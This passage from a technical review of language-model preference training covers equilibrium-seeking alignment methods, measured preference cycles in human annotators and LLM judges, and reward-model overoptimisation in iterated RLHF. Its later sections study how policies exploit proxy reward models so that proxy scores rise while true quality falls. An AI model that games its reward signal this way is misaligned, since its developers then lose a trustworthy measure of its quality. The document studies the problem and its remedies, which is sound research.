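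Tiapkin and colleagues' results partly separate the two explanations. All three of their methods trained on fresh answers and beat the supervised model in 93 to 94 per cent of comparisons. Online DPO, which assumes Bradley–Terry, beat online IPO, which aims for the equilibrium, in 52.8 per cent of comparisons. We would expect the opposite if cycles mattered much on these prompts. Nash Prox differs from online IPO mainly in its second anchor, so its lead over online IPO is evidence for more stable training.

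In a more direct test, Huang and colleagues kept the algorithm fixed and changed the preference model. When they trained the larger Gemma-2-9B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 38.4 per cent to 48.8 with SPPO and a Bradley–Terry model, and to 52.2 with their full method. The Bradley–Terry model, which cannot represent cycles, therefore achieved about three-quarters of the improvement. The full method also reduces the weight of the cyclic part early in training. That weight is $1 - 1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, which is zero in the first round and 0.42 in the third, while the score's weight is always above 1. The full method's advantage over plain SPPO with the same preference model therefore cannot come from giving cycles more weight.

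A decisive experiment would give each method the same number of fresh comparisons, from annotators whose preferences contain known cycles in one condition and no cycles in the other. An equilibrium method should have a larger advantage when there are cycles. Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on preference models alone, using prompts with three answers in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. Their model learned this pattern faster than GPM did. This shows that the model can learn cycles, but not that ordinary preference data contain enough of them to matter.

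### What happens to minorities

A Nash equilibrium policy can always give the same answer, just as a reward maximiser can. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, if no two answers tie, such an equilibrium exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. They also prove that this equilibrium is then the only one. For example, if 51 per cent of annotators prefer one of two answers, the unpenalised equilibrium never gives the other. Without a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy mixes at least three answers, because if it mixed only two, one would beat the other.

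A policy therefore mixes answers because every answer loses to some other, not because people disagree. Liu and colleagues regard the mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, and argue that a Condorcet winner is unlikely when the list of answers is long. That argument depends on how often majority preferences form cycles in practice. When there is a winner, a KL penalty gives minority preferences some protection. With two answers, a reference policy that gives them equal probability, and $\beta = 0.01$, the penalised equilibrium gives a 51 per cent majority's answer 73 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for RLHF. But it gives a 60 per cent majority's answer 99.995 per cent of the time.

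Liu and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium uses only answers from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every answer outside it. The reason is simple. Suppose a policy sometimes gives an answer from outside the set. Compare it with a copy that drops those answers and keeps the rest in the same proportions. The two tie whenever both give an answer from the set, and the copy has the advantage whenever the original gives an outsider. The copy therefore wins more than half the time, so the original was not an equilibrium. (If the policy never gives an answer from the set, any member of the set beats it.)

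An answer can belong to the Smith set and still get no probability at equilibrium. In one of their examples, every majority is 2 to 1. Answer 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. Answer 4 beats answer 1 but loses to the other two. It belongs to the Smith set because it beats a member of the set. The only equilibrium is an even mixture of answers 1, 2 and 3, and answer 4 gets no probability because it wins only four-ninths of its comparisons with that mixture.

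Changing the payoffs does not make an equilibrium reproduce the split of opinion. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, let the payoff be any function of the preference probability. They prove that no smooth function learnable from pairwise preferences guarantees a unique equilibrium that matches a target policy reflecting everyone's preferences, even when Bradley–Terry holds. Developers who want to match the split need a different method, such as the entropy term or the mixtures of reward functions described earlier.

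### Learned judges and extra players

In practice the annotator in the game is a learned preference model, so training finds an equilibrium of that model's preferences. Shi and colleagues show that the policy still settles on the Condorcet winner if the model predicts the right majority preference for every pair of answers, even if its percentages are inaccurate, and gives an answer a 50% chance of beating itself. If its predictions for the two orders of a pair also add up to one, the policy stays within the Smith set, although it may mix answers in the wrong proportions.

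But the condition covers every pair, including answers that no annotator has seen. When a majority is only 51 per cent, an error of two percentage points can reverse it, and one reversal can replace a Condorcet winner with a cycle. Searching for an equilibrium may also make such errors more harmful, since each policy is trained to beat its opponent as the preference model scores them, whether or not people would agree.

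Some newer methods add more players. Nan and colleagues mention MNPO, which trains a policy against several earlier or different opponents. If every player's payoff is its average win rate against the others under the same annotators, a policy that is an equilibrium when everyone uses it is also an equilibrium of the two-player game, so the target does not change. With different judges or other payoffs, the minimax argument no longer applies. An equilibrium still exists for a finite list of answers, but there may be several with different payoffs, and a policy from one of them may do badly if the other players do not use their policies from the same equilibrium.

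## Measurements of cycles in human and machine judgments

Equilibrium methods are worth the extra computation only if majority preferences form cycles among answers good enough for the policy to give. Much of the human evidence comes from outside language modelling, from choices between gambles, rankings of sushi and designers' opinions of images. Most measurements on written answers test machine judges.

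### Can one person prefer in a circle?

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce cycles after several earlier experiments had found no reliable ones. He suspected that people ignore small differences even on the dimension they care about most. For example, an employer might value intelligence above experience but not trust a gap of less than three IQ points. If each candidate in a row is slightly brighter and less experienced than the last, this employer prefers the more experienced of any two neighbours, but the brighter of the two candidates at the ends.

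Tversky built the same structure into five gambles. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Each card showed the chance as a black sector on a disc, without a number, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay. He screened 18 Harvard students, kept the 8 who seemed prone to the pattern, and had each of them compare every pair 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight produced cycles. One student chose the larger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of comparisons between neighbours, but when comparing the two gambles furthest apart, chose the one with better odds 85 per cent of the time. Another student described choosing this way in an interview and, when asked, did not think it would lead to cycles but was not sure.

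The experiment was meant to show that cycles can occur, not that they are common. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the screening pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky widened the gaps in probability.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a person can have a consistent ranking at every moment and still produce a cycle if the ranking changes. In their example, a professor teaches in three different buildings during the week and, given two places to meet a student, always chooses the one nearer to that day's classroom. Over the week, the choices between three meeting places form a two-thirds cycle. The example has the same structure as the one with three annotators, with each day's ranking in place of an annotator's.

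Changing rankings cannot produce every cycle, though. A ranking agrees with at most two of the three links in a three-way cycle, so for any mixture of rankings

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2.$$

The five shares for the student described above add up to 4.10, just over the limit of 4 for a five-way cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues tested each student's choices against all the three-way limits and found that chance could easily explain this student's excess. Only one of the eight students exceeded the limits significantly. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices, both from the same student, exceeded the limits significantly, as did 4 of 107 pooled datasets from earlier studies. Both rates are below the 5 per cent false-alarm rate that the test allows.

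Tversky's data are still somewhat disputed. Regenwetter and colleagues cite a 2005 Bayesian reanalysis that supported his conclusion, but object that it left out models in which rankings change. Newer experiments agree with theirs. Birnbaum (2010) found very few people who showed a cyclic pattern predicted by a rule of Tversky's type.

The outcome of preference training depends on the choice probabilities, so a cycle in them has the same effect whatever its cause. Whether a person is inconsistent or merely changeable therefore matters less than the limit on how strong a cycle consistent annotators can produce by disagreeing. For a three-way cycle, that limit is two-thirds, below the 80 per cent used in the earlier worked examples. At two-thirds, with the same settings as before ($\alpha = 0.5$, $\lambda = 1$), repeated IPO oscillates when $\beta$ is below 0.11 instead of 0.2, and repeated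 DPO when it is below 0.44 instead of 0.8. The usual KL weights of 0.01 to 0.1 are still low enough for both to oscillate.

### Cycles in small panels

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a panel's majorities form cycles. Ten professional designers, in two panels of five, compared images that four models had made from the same prompt. They judged the images on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each. No designer's own choices contained a cycle, but the designers could keep comparing until their ranking settled, which may have removed some cycles. The panels' majorities formed a cycle on 6 to 15 per cent of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with the 21 per cent expected if five people chose rankings at random. In panels of five drawn from older datasets, majorities formed cycles 11 per cent of the time for sushi,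 15 per cent for films and 6 per cent for photo-style images.

A low rate of cycles is compatible with deep disagreement. If three designers hold one ranking and two hold the opposite one, the majority follows the three and there is no cycle. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common order, with individual noise, and that the low rates rule out rival camps, but the second conclusion does not seem to follow.

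A panel of five may also produce a cycle that doesn't exist in the population it came from. Nearly half of the pairs in TASTE split 3 to 2, so replacing one designer could have reversed the majority on any of those pairs. To see how large this effect can be, suppose that Bradley–Terry holds exactly and that 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C, and 69 per cent prefer A to C. Suppose also that different annotators vote on each pair.

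| Votes per pair | Chance that the majorities form a cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 101 | under 0.1% |

With one vote per pair, a population with no cycle in its preferences produces almost as many cyclic triples as coin flips would (25 per cent). Raw counts of cycles from data with few votes per pair are therefore weak evidence that the population's preferences are cyclic.

### Long lists of answers

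Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one cycle in the majority preferences approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers, $n$, grows. They assume at least three annotators, each of whom draws a ranking of the answers at random, with some rankings allowed to be more likely than others, within bounds.

When all rankings are equally likely, a short argument gives this rate. Three annotators can rank three answers in $6^3 = 216$ ways, of which 12 produce a cycle, so a given triple is cyclic with probability 1/18. Now divide the $n$ answers into $n/3$ separate triples. The rankings within them are independent, so

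$$P(\text{no cycle}) \le \left(\tfrac{17}{18}\right)^{n/3}.$$

For 300 answers the bound is 0.3 per cent. But in this case the whole population is split evenly on every pair. The cycles exist only because three people are voting, and we could learn nothing from them about what a larger group prefers.

A cycle in a long list also need not involve the best answers. Suppose everyone agrees on the best answer and the other 299 are mediocre. The mediocre ones will probably form cycles, but the best answer is still a Condorcet winner, and the unpenalised equilibrium policy always gives it. Even with random rankings, Condorcet winners disappear much more slowly than cycles appear as the list grows. Liu and colleagues prove that with three annotators the chance of a winner falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Going from 100 answers to 400 about halves it, while the bound on the chance of no cycle shrinks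 by a factor of 300. So equilibrium methods should be judged by how often cycles occur at the top of the list, which is much rarer than a cycle anywhere.

Human votes on chatbots are consistent with this. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) tabulated votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different language models. GPT-4 beat every other selected model more than half the time, even though the models as a whole did not form a consistent order. These votes are pooled over prompts, so a model can win overall even if the answers to a particular prompt form a cycle.

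Direct measurements for single prompts are scarce. They require at least three people to compare every pair among at least three written answers, and preference data isn't usually collected that way. A cycle can't appear when a prompt has only two answers, or when one annotator ranks all the answers, as in the InstructGPT team's data. So nobody can say with much confidence how often majorities form cycles among good answers to ordinary prompts. The TASTE figures are the closest substitute, but they concern images.

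### Cycles made by mixing criteria

Researchers constructed the cycles in some datasets. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, which introduced the vector-based preference model GPM, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They joined comparisons made on different criteria into cycles. For example, one answer might beat a second on honesty but lose to a third on helpfulness, while the second beats the third on another criterion. The cycles in the HelpSteer matrices used to simulate repeated training have a similar origin.

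GPM predicted these preferences with 100 per cent accuracy, and a Bradley–Terry reward model with 50 to 63 per cent. Zhang and colleagues compare the latter to random guessing, which is a little unfair. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three preferences in a three-way cycle right, so its maximum accuracy is 67 per cent if the test covers whole cycles. The experiment was not designed to measure how often cycles occur.

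Cycles are easy to find this way. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats performance metrics, such as accuracy, running time and output length, as voters choosing between pairs of models on each subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. At least one trio of metrics produced a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. But the long-list effect applies here too, because a single cycle was enough for a subject to count, and there are 20 ways to choose three of the six metrics and many ways to choose three models.

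### Machine judges

Language models now supply many of the labels used in preference training, and their consistency is much cheaper to test than that of human annotators. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers to AlpacaEval prompts. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because judges often favour an answer for its position.

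Their simpler measure is the percentage of prompts on which a judge's preferences among three models' answers are inconsistent. It ignores how large the inconsistency is. If the judge is certain that A beats B and B beats C, a 49 per cent chance for A against C counts the same as no chance at all. The other measure, soft non-transitivity deviation, predicts each win rate from the other two. With $s_{AC}$ and $s_{BC}$ for the log-odds of A and of B against C, the prediction is

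$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_{AC} - s_{BC}).$$

The measure is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between predicted and actual win rates, which is zero when they agree. Because the predictions assume a Bradley–Terry model, the divergence can be positive even when the judge's preferences contain no cycle.

| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo: inconsistent prompts | GPT-4-Turbo: soft deviation | GPT-3.5-Turbo: inconsistent prompts | GPT-3.5-Turbo: soft deviation |
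|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best well ahead of middle, middle well ahead of worst | 4.0% | 0.112 | 21.4% | 0.265 |
| Best and middle close, worst well behind | 4.0% | 0.122 | 22.9% | 0.263 |
| Best well ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 0.134 | 22.5% | 0.259 |
| All three close | 8.5% | 0.143 | 20.9% | 0.263 |

GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent about twice as often when the models it compared were close in quality as when they were far apart. This is a problem for training because a policy's own samples are often close in quality, especially late in a run. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of inconsistency was near the 25 per cent expected of coin flips, whichever models it compared. Xu and colleagues suggest that it could not tell the answers apart and that its choices reflected its biases instead. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all prompts, no cycles remained among the 20 models they tested,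 but the ranking still depended on which model was the common opponent.

Later models are not always more consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7 per cent of cases when GPT-4o judged long answers to questions, compared with 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026.

Cycles can look rare or common depending on whether they are counted per triple or per document. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When they assessed coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1 per cent of triples were cyclic, but 33 to 50 per cent of documents had at least one cycle. For fluency, the share of documents reached 67 per cent with one judge. Much of the gap between the two measures arises because eight summaries form 56 triples, any of which can be cyclic,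 though Gupta and Kumar present it as hidden unreliability. If each triple had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being cyclic, 36 per cent of documents would have a cycle, and the judge with that rate had 33 per cent. For the judge with the 4.1 per cent rate, the same calculation gives 90 per cent of documents, against 50 per cent observed. That judge's cycles were concentrated in fewer documents, with as many as 17 of the 56 triples cyclic in a single document.

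*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a still larger figure, 68 per cent for Qwen2.5-Max. It counts the share of answers that belong to any cyclic group, and treats a pair as tied when the judge's choice changes with the order of presentation. If the judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C, all three answers count as non-transitive, though no strict cycle exists. So the figure can't be compared with the 4 to 8 per cent that Xu and colleagues found.

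### One noisy ordering or several?

If a judge's choices came from a single ordering plus random noise, its preferences would be strongly transitive, which rules out cycles and some milder inconsistencies. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open-weight models. The models repeatedly compared 50 items in each of four tasks: jokes, moral dilemmas about a runaway car, the populations of US cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly all cases, the violations were larger than one noisy ordering could explain, and they remained significant when the prompt wording and the order of presentation were held fixed. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

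Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of several Bradley–Terry orderings, assuming that the language model draws one of them for each choice. The mixture often predicted unseen choices better than a single ordering did, and the effective number of orderings ranged from 1 to almost 5. They interpret this as a sign that models contain plural preferences, like a population of people. That is plausible for moral dilemmas, where human choices also needed the equivalent of 2.6 orderings. It is less convincing for city populations, where OLMo 3 7B needed 4.9 orderings. Those questions have correct answers, so the orderings look more like different ways of guessing than different values.

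A mixture of orderings cannot explain every machine cycle either. Like a mixture of people, it must obey the two-thirds limit. A judge that gives the same cyclic answers every time exceeds that limit, so its cycles must have another cause, such as a rule like the one Tversky described or a bias towards one position.

### Remedies

Collecting more votes per pair removes cycles caused by noise. A machine judge at temperature zero nearly always repeats its answer, so developers have to vary the wording and the order, or use several judges. Deleting the cycles does little to improve agreement with people. Gupta and Kumar reversed the fewest preferences needed to remove all cycles, then compared the resulting rankings with human ratings. Agreement rose for one judge, fell for another and stayed the same for two. Yu and colleagues trained a judge on data after filtering out inconsistent comparisons.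 Their measure of non-transitivity fell from 64 to 51 per cent, but agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

When the criterion changes from pair to pair, extra votes only make the cycle more certain. Developers can instead collect judgments on one criterion at a time and combine them with fixed weights, since a weighted sum of scores cannot produce a cycle. They still have to choose the weights, and people may disagree about those.

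Neither measure removes cycles that come from disagreement between people. The remaining options are to accept a compromise score, to mix answers as the equilibrium methods do, or to give different people different policies. To find out whether a cycle comes from such disagreement, researchers would need the same annotators to compare every pair several times under a stated criterion. TASTE comes fairly close, because most of its criteria were specific and its designers' individual choices contained no cycles. But each panel had only five designers, so a real division of opinion is hard to distinguish from chance in who was asked.

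## Experiments with simulated annotators: reward-model drift and overoptimisation

Five designers are too few to represent a population, and most researchers cannot afford to ask hundreds of people about a policy at every stage of its training. Many experiments therefore use a large "gold" reward model as the simulated annotator and define its scores as true quality.

### The gold-model design

The standard design comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their simulated annotator, or gold model, was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked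 its proxy and gold scores, both shifted so that the initial policy scored zero.

They optimised with PPO and with *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the language model unchanged, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The best-of-n policy has a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ from the original, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

With both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and later fell. This is overoptimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold scores with

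$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\rho - \kappa d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\rho - \kappa \log d).$$

The constants $\rho$ and $\kappa$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, $\rho$ measures how fast quality rises at first and $\kappa$ how fast the gains erode. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \rho/(2\kappa)$ and returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\rho/\kappa - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right near the start, because its slope there is infinite. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then successfully predicted the gold scores up to $n = 60{,}000$.

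*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. In slides for an RLHF course, Lambert describes the same pattern in practical training runs, where the training reward keeps rising while other evaluations peak and decline.

Larger proxy reward models and more data both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

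The result for the KL penalty is more surprising, because in theory $\beta$ determines which policy is optimal, but in these experiments it determined only how far training went. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Most of their runs had no penalty. Without it, the optimal policy puts all probability on the answers with the highest proxy score, so training passes through the policy with the highest gold score on the way to that optimum.

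### Noise, and answers outside the usual range

Suppose that a proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for noise that happens to be positive, so each extra point of proxy score brings only 0.8 points of gold score on average. This effect, called *regressional* Goodhart, makes the gains smaller than the proxy score suggests, but the gold score still rises. Since the measured gold scores fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have some other form or that some other effect is involved.

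One possible explanation is *extremal* Goodhart, in which a pattern that holds among ordinary answers breaks down among unusual ones. More data from the current policy should help, because it adds the unusual answers to the training set. Gao and colleagues' online summary, *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, therefore predicts that repeated rounds of RLHF will reduce extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart.

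How much divergence a dataset can support is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model the true scores of answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy with KL divergence $K$ can then raise the average true score by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The labels also carry no information about answers that nobody compared, and $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. Combining the two limits gives

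$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that suit a given prompt. Once there are plenty of comparisons, doubling their number adds only about 0.7 to the useful KL divergence. With $p = 1$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain by 38 per cent.

The test of the formula used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve of this shape accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the gains. I don't think the close fit supports the assumption of independent scores, because a neural reward model can generalise from the answers in its training data to similar ones. The experiments optimised by best-of-n and by reweighting the reference policy's answers. PPO, by contrast, can move a policy to texts that the reference would almost never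 write, where the gold score may fall instead of levelling off.

### When the reward model goes stale

A reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers can mislead training even if it was fitted on unlimited data. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) trace the problem to reward models that are too simple to represent human judgement exactly. As with cyclic preferences, the best-fitting scores then depend on which answers the model was trained on, so scores fitted to the starting policy's answers are out of date after the first update. The gradient is generally wrong from then on, and training may miss the best policy however long it runs.

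Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length $x$, in hundreds of words, and equals $4x - x^2$, so the best length is 200 words. The starting policy writes 100 words on average, with a standard deviation of 25. The reward model can only be a straight line, and to keep the arithmetic simple, it learns from numerical ratings instead of comparisons. The best-fitting line for the starting policy's answers has a slope of 2, because longer answers are better at around 100 words.

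Training can also proceed in rounds at $\beta = 0.1$, with each round using the latest policy as the reference. If lengths are normally distributed, moving to the RLHF optimum shifts the average length by the slope times the variance divided by $\beta$. With the original line, that is 125 words per round.

| Round | Length, original line | Score under that line | True quality | Length, new line each round | True quality |
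|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 100 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 225 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 225 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 350 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 194 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 475 | 10.4 | −3.6 | 202 | 3.9 |

If the original line is kept, the learned score rises steadily while quality peaks and then collapses. Refitting the line to each round's answers prevents this, and the policy settles at 200 words. A reward model that could represent the curve exactly would not need refitting if its data covered the longer answers.

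Fresh labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones. If $\pi_1$ wrote the answers and $\pi_t$ is the current policy, they multiply the loss on each recorded comparison by

$$w = \frac{\pi_t(y_w)\,\pi_t(y_l)}{\pi_1(y_w)\,\pi_1(y_l)}.$$

This method, *importance weighting*, gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to produce. With enough data, the weighted loss equals the loss on the current policy's own answers. But some weights become enormous. In the length example, only about one starting answer in 30,000 has more than 200 words, so the corrected line would depend on a handful of comparisons.

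Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments. They retrain the reward model at intervals instead of after every update, and each time make the latest policy the reference for the KL penalty. They use an 8-billion-parameter gold model to supply the labels and to judge the final policies against the reference answers in each dataset.

| Task | Policy | Win rate, standard RLHF | Win rate, three corrected stages |
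|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Pythia-1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summarisation | Pythia-2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summarisation | Pythia-6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summarisation | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat | Pythia-1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several training runs. The improvement on summarisation is large and consistent, but probably owes little to importance weighting. With an exponent of 0.001, a pair that has become a million times as likely gets a weight of 1.01, so the corrected reward model learns from practically the same data and weights as the original. A separate comparison on Pythia-1B supports this. PPO had a win rate of 59.6 per cent. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 68.6 per cent with two stages and 71.7 per cent with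 three. Exponents up to 0.03 did no better than 0.001.

With a fixed reward model and exact optimisation, moving the reference is equivalent to lowering $\beta$. Ackermann and colleagues tried other values of $\beta$ with ordinary PPO, which helped but did not match their method, so something about training in stages seems to matter too. The clearest evidence for the weighting itself comes from a two-dimensional toy problem in which they used the full weights. Their method came close to the optimum after three stages, while the true reward under standard PPO rose and then fell.

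Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, also avoid collecting new labels. They feed the policy's internal activations into the reward model and update a small part of the reward model at every step. Each update treats the answer the reward model scores highest in a group as the winner and the one it scores lowest as the loser. They report better summaries and chat answers than standard training produced. But if the reward model overrates a bad answer enough to rank it first, these labels repeat the mistake, so the method cannot replace fresh judgements.

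### Retraining on fresh labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the effect of fresh labels. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new reward model, followed by a new policy with PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. Nearly all the results are averages over eight runs.

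In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and ended below that of the starting policy. When each new policy started from the supervised model, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence by the fourth round. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but for most versions of the method the gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every version. This roughly matches the prediction about extremal and regressional Goodhart, although the experiment did not separate the two.

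Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, perhaps mostly because it provided more data. A pooled dataset has 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, while the first round's 1,000 fall below the threshold at which Gao and colleagues' proxies began to learn. Quantity doesn't explain all of the improvement, though, because reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons, or on a mixed sample of the same size, also did much better than the first round's.

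Restarting every round from the supervised model was the most reliable choice of starting policy. When each round continued from the previous policy, training overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with the average gold score at or below zero in rounds three and four. By then the policy's answers had become less varied, which leaves fewer distinct answers for a new reward model to rank. Starting partway between the old and new policies allowed steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover.

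### How retraining can fail

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining the reward model can reinforce the errors it should correct. An answer earns a score from the current reward model, and it also enters the training data for the next one, which changes the scores of later answers. Standard training accounts only for the first effect. They derive the missing part of the gradient and call it the *steering term*. In a simplified form, it lowers an answer's reward in proportion to how much the reward model overrates it, and raises the reward of underrated answers.

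Including the second effect can help. Suppose again that the reward model fits numerical ratings by least squares and includes an adjustable constant. After fitting, its errors average zero over the policy's answers, because otherwise changing the constant would reduce the loss. The policy's average score after retraining therefore equals its average true quality, so the policy that maximises its score after retraining also has the highest true quality, even if the reward model is much too simple. Standard training instead maximises the score under the model fitted to the previous policy's answers, and that model is right on average only for those answers.

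This also explains how the process can fail to settle. In the length example, fitting a new line every round multiplies the distance from 200 words by $1 - 0.125/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is −0.25, and the average length approaches 200 words. Below $\beta = 0.0625$ the policy moves too far before the next correction and overshoots by more each time: at $\beta = 0.06$ the average length goes from 100 words to 308, 83 and 327. Cyclic preferences can also make repeated training oscillate, even without a reward model, but in this example everyone agrees on the best answer.

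With many features, the overrated region can move instead. The policy shifts towards answers that the reward model overrates. Retraining lowers their scores, but a small reward model that fits the new answers may lose accuracy on others, and the policy then moves to those. If both answers in every new pair come from the current policy, they may also all come to share a flaw, such as padding, and the reward model then cannot learn from the comparisons that the flaw is bad. Comparing new answers with the reference policy's answers, as Gauthier and colleagues do, reduces this risk.

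In their simulations, the policy chose a point in ten dimensions, and a small neural network learned how good each point was from the last 50 samples. Standard training stayed far from the optimum. Using a much larger network or keeping the whole history of samples largely removed the problem, but increasing the memory to 500 samples did not reliably help.

They then trained the small language model Llama-3.2-1B for 500 steps. At each step, the policy generated eight answers and was trained to imitate the one with the highest selection score. The standard version used only the reward model's score. Two other versions added an estimate of the steering term, which one of them computed from the simulated annotator's own preferences. A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the policies' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

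| Version with the steering term | Wins | Losses to standard training | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the annotator's preferences when selecting | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimates the term from changes in the reward model | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because in practice nobody can consult the annotators about every candidate answer. Its lead is small, comes from a single training run, and could plausibly be chance. The simulated annotator was a frozen copy of the original Llama model, and it preferred whichever answer to which that model assigned the higher probability, which has little to do with truth. Gauthier and colleagues compare final policies, so the experiment does not show that quality under standard training fell from round to round. The evidence from the simulations that collapse can happen is stronger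 than the evidence from the language-model test that it does happen.

The two groups' results are compatible. Retraining should reduce overoptimisation when the reward model is large enough for the task and is trained on all the comparisons so far, and when each policy restarts from the supervised model. Collapse is most likely when a small reward model is trained only on recent answers and training continues from a policy that exploited the previous reward model. The restart may matter most, because Wolf and colleagues saw improvement even with tiny reward models trained only on the latest data, as long as they restarted the policy.

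### Small changes in the scores

Each retraining changes the scores slightly, and a policy that only maximises reward can then switch answers completely, as in the earlier example with three types of annotator. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that this can happen whenever several answers tie for the best score, because any bonus for one of them makes it the only optimum. If the policy mixes $m$ tied answers evenly, the bonus moves $(m-1)/m$ of its probability onto the favoured answer. Ties or near-ties are common in language, where many answers to a question may be equally good.

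Regularisation removes the jump, as Xu proves for an entropy bonus. Suppose a policy chooses whole answers, no score changes by more than $\Delta$, and the bonus has weight $\tau$. Then at most a share $\Delta/(2\tau)$ of the probability can move. The same bound holds for the KL penalty, with $\beta$ in place of $\tau$, because the RLHF optimum has the same exponential form.

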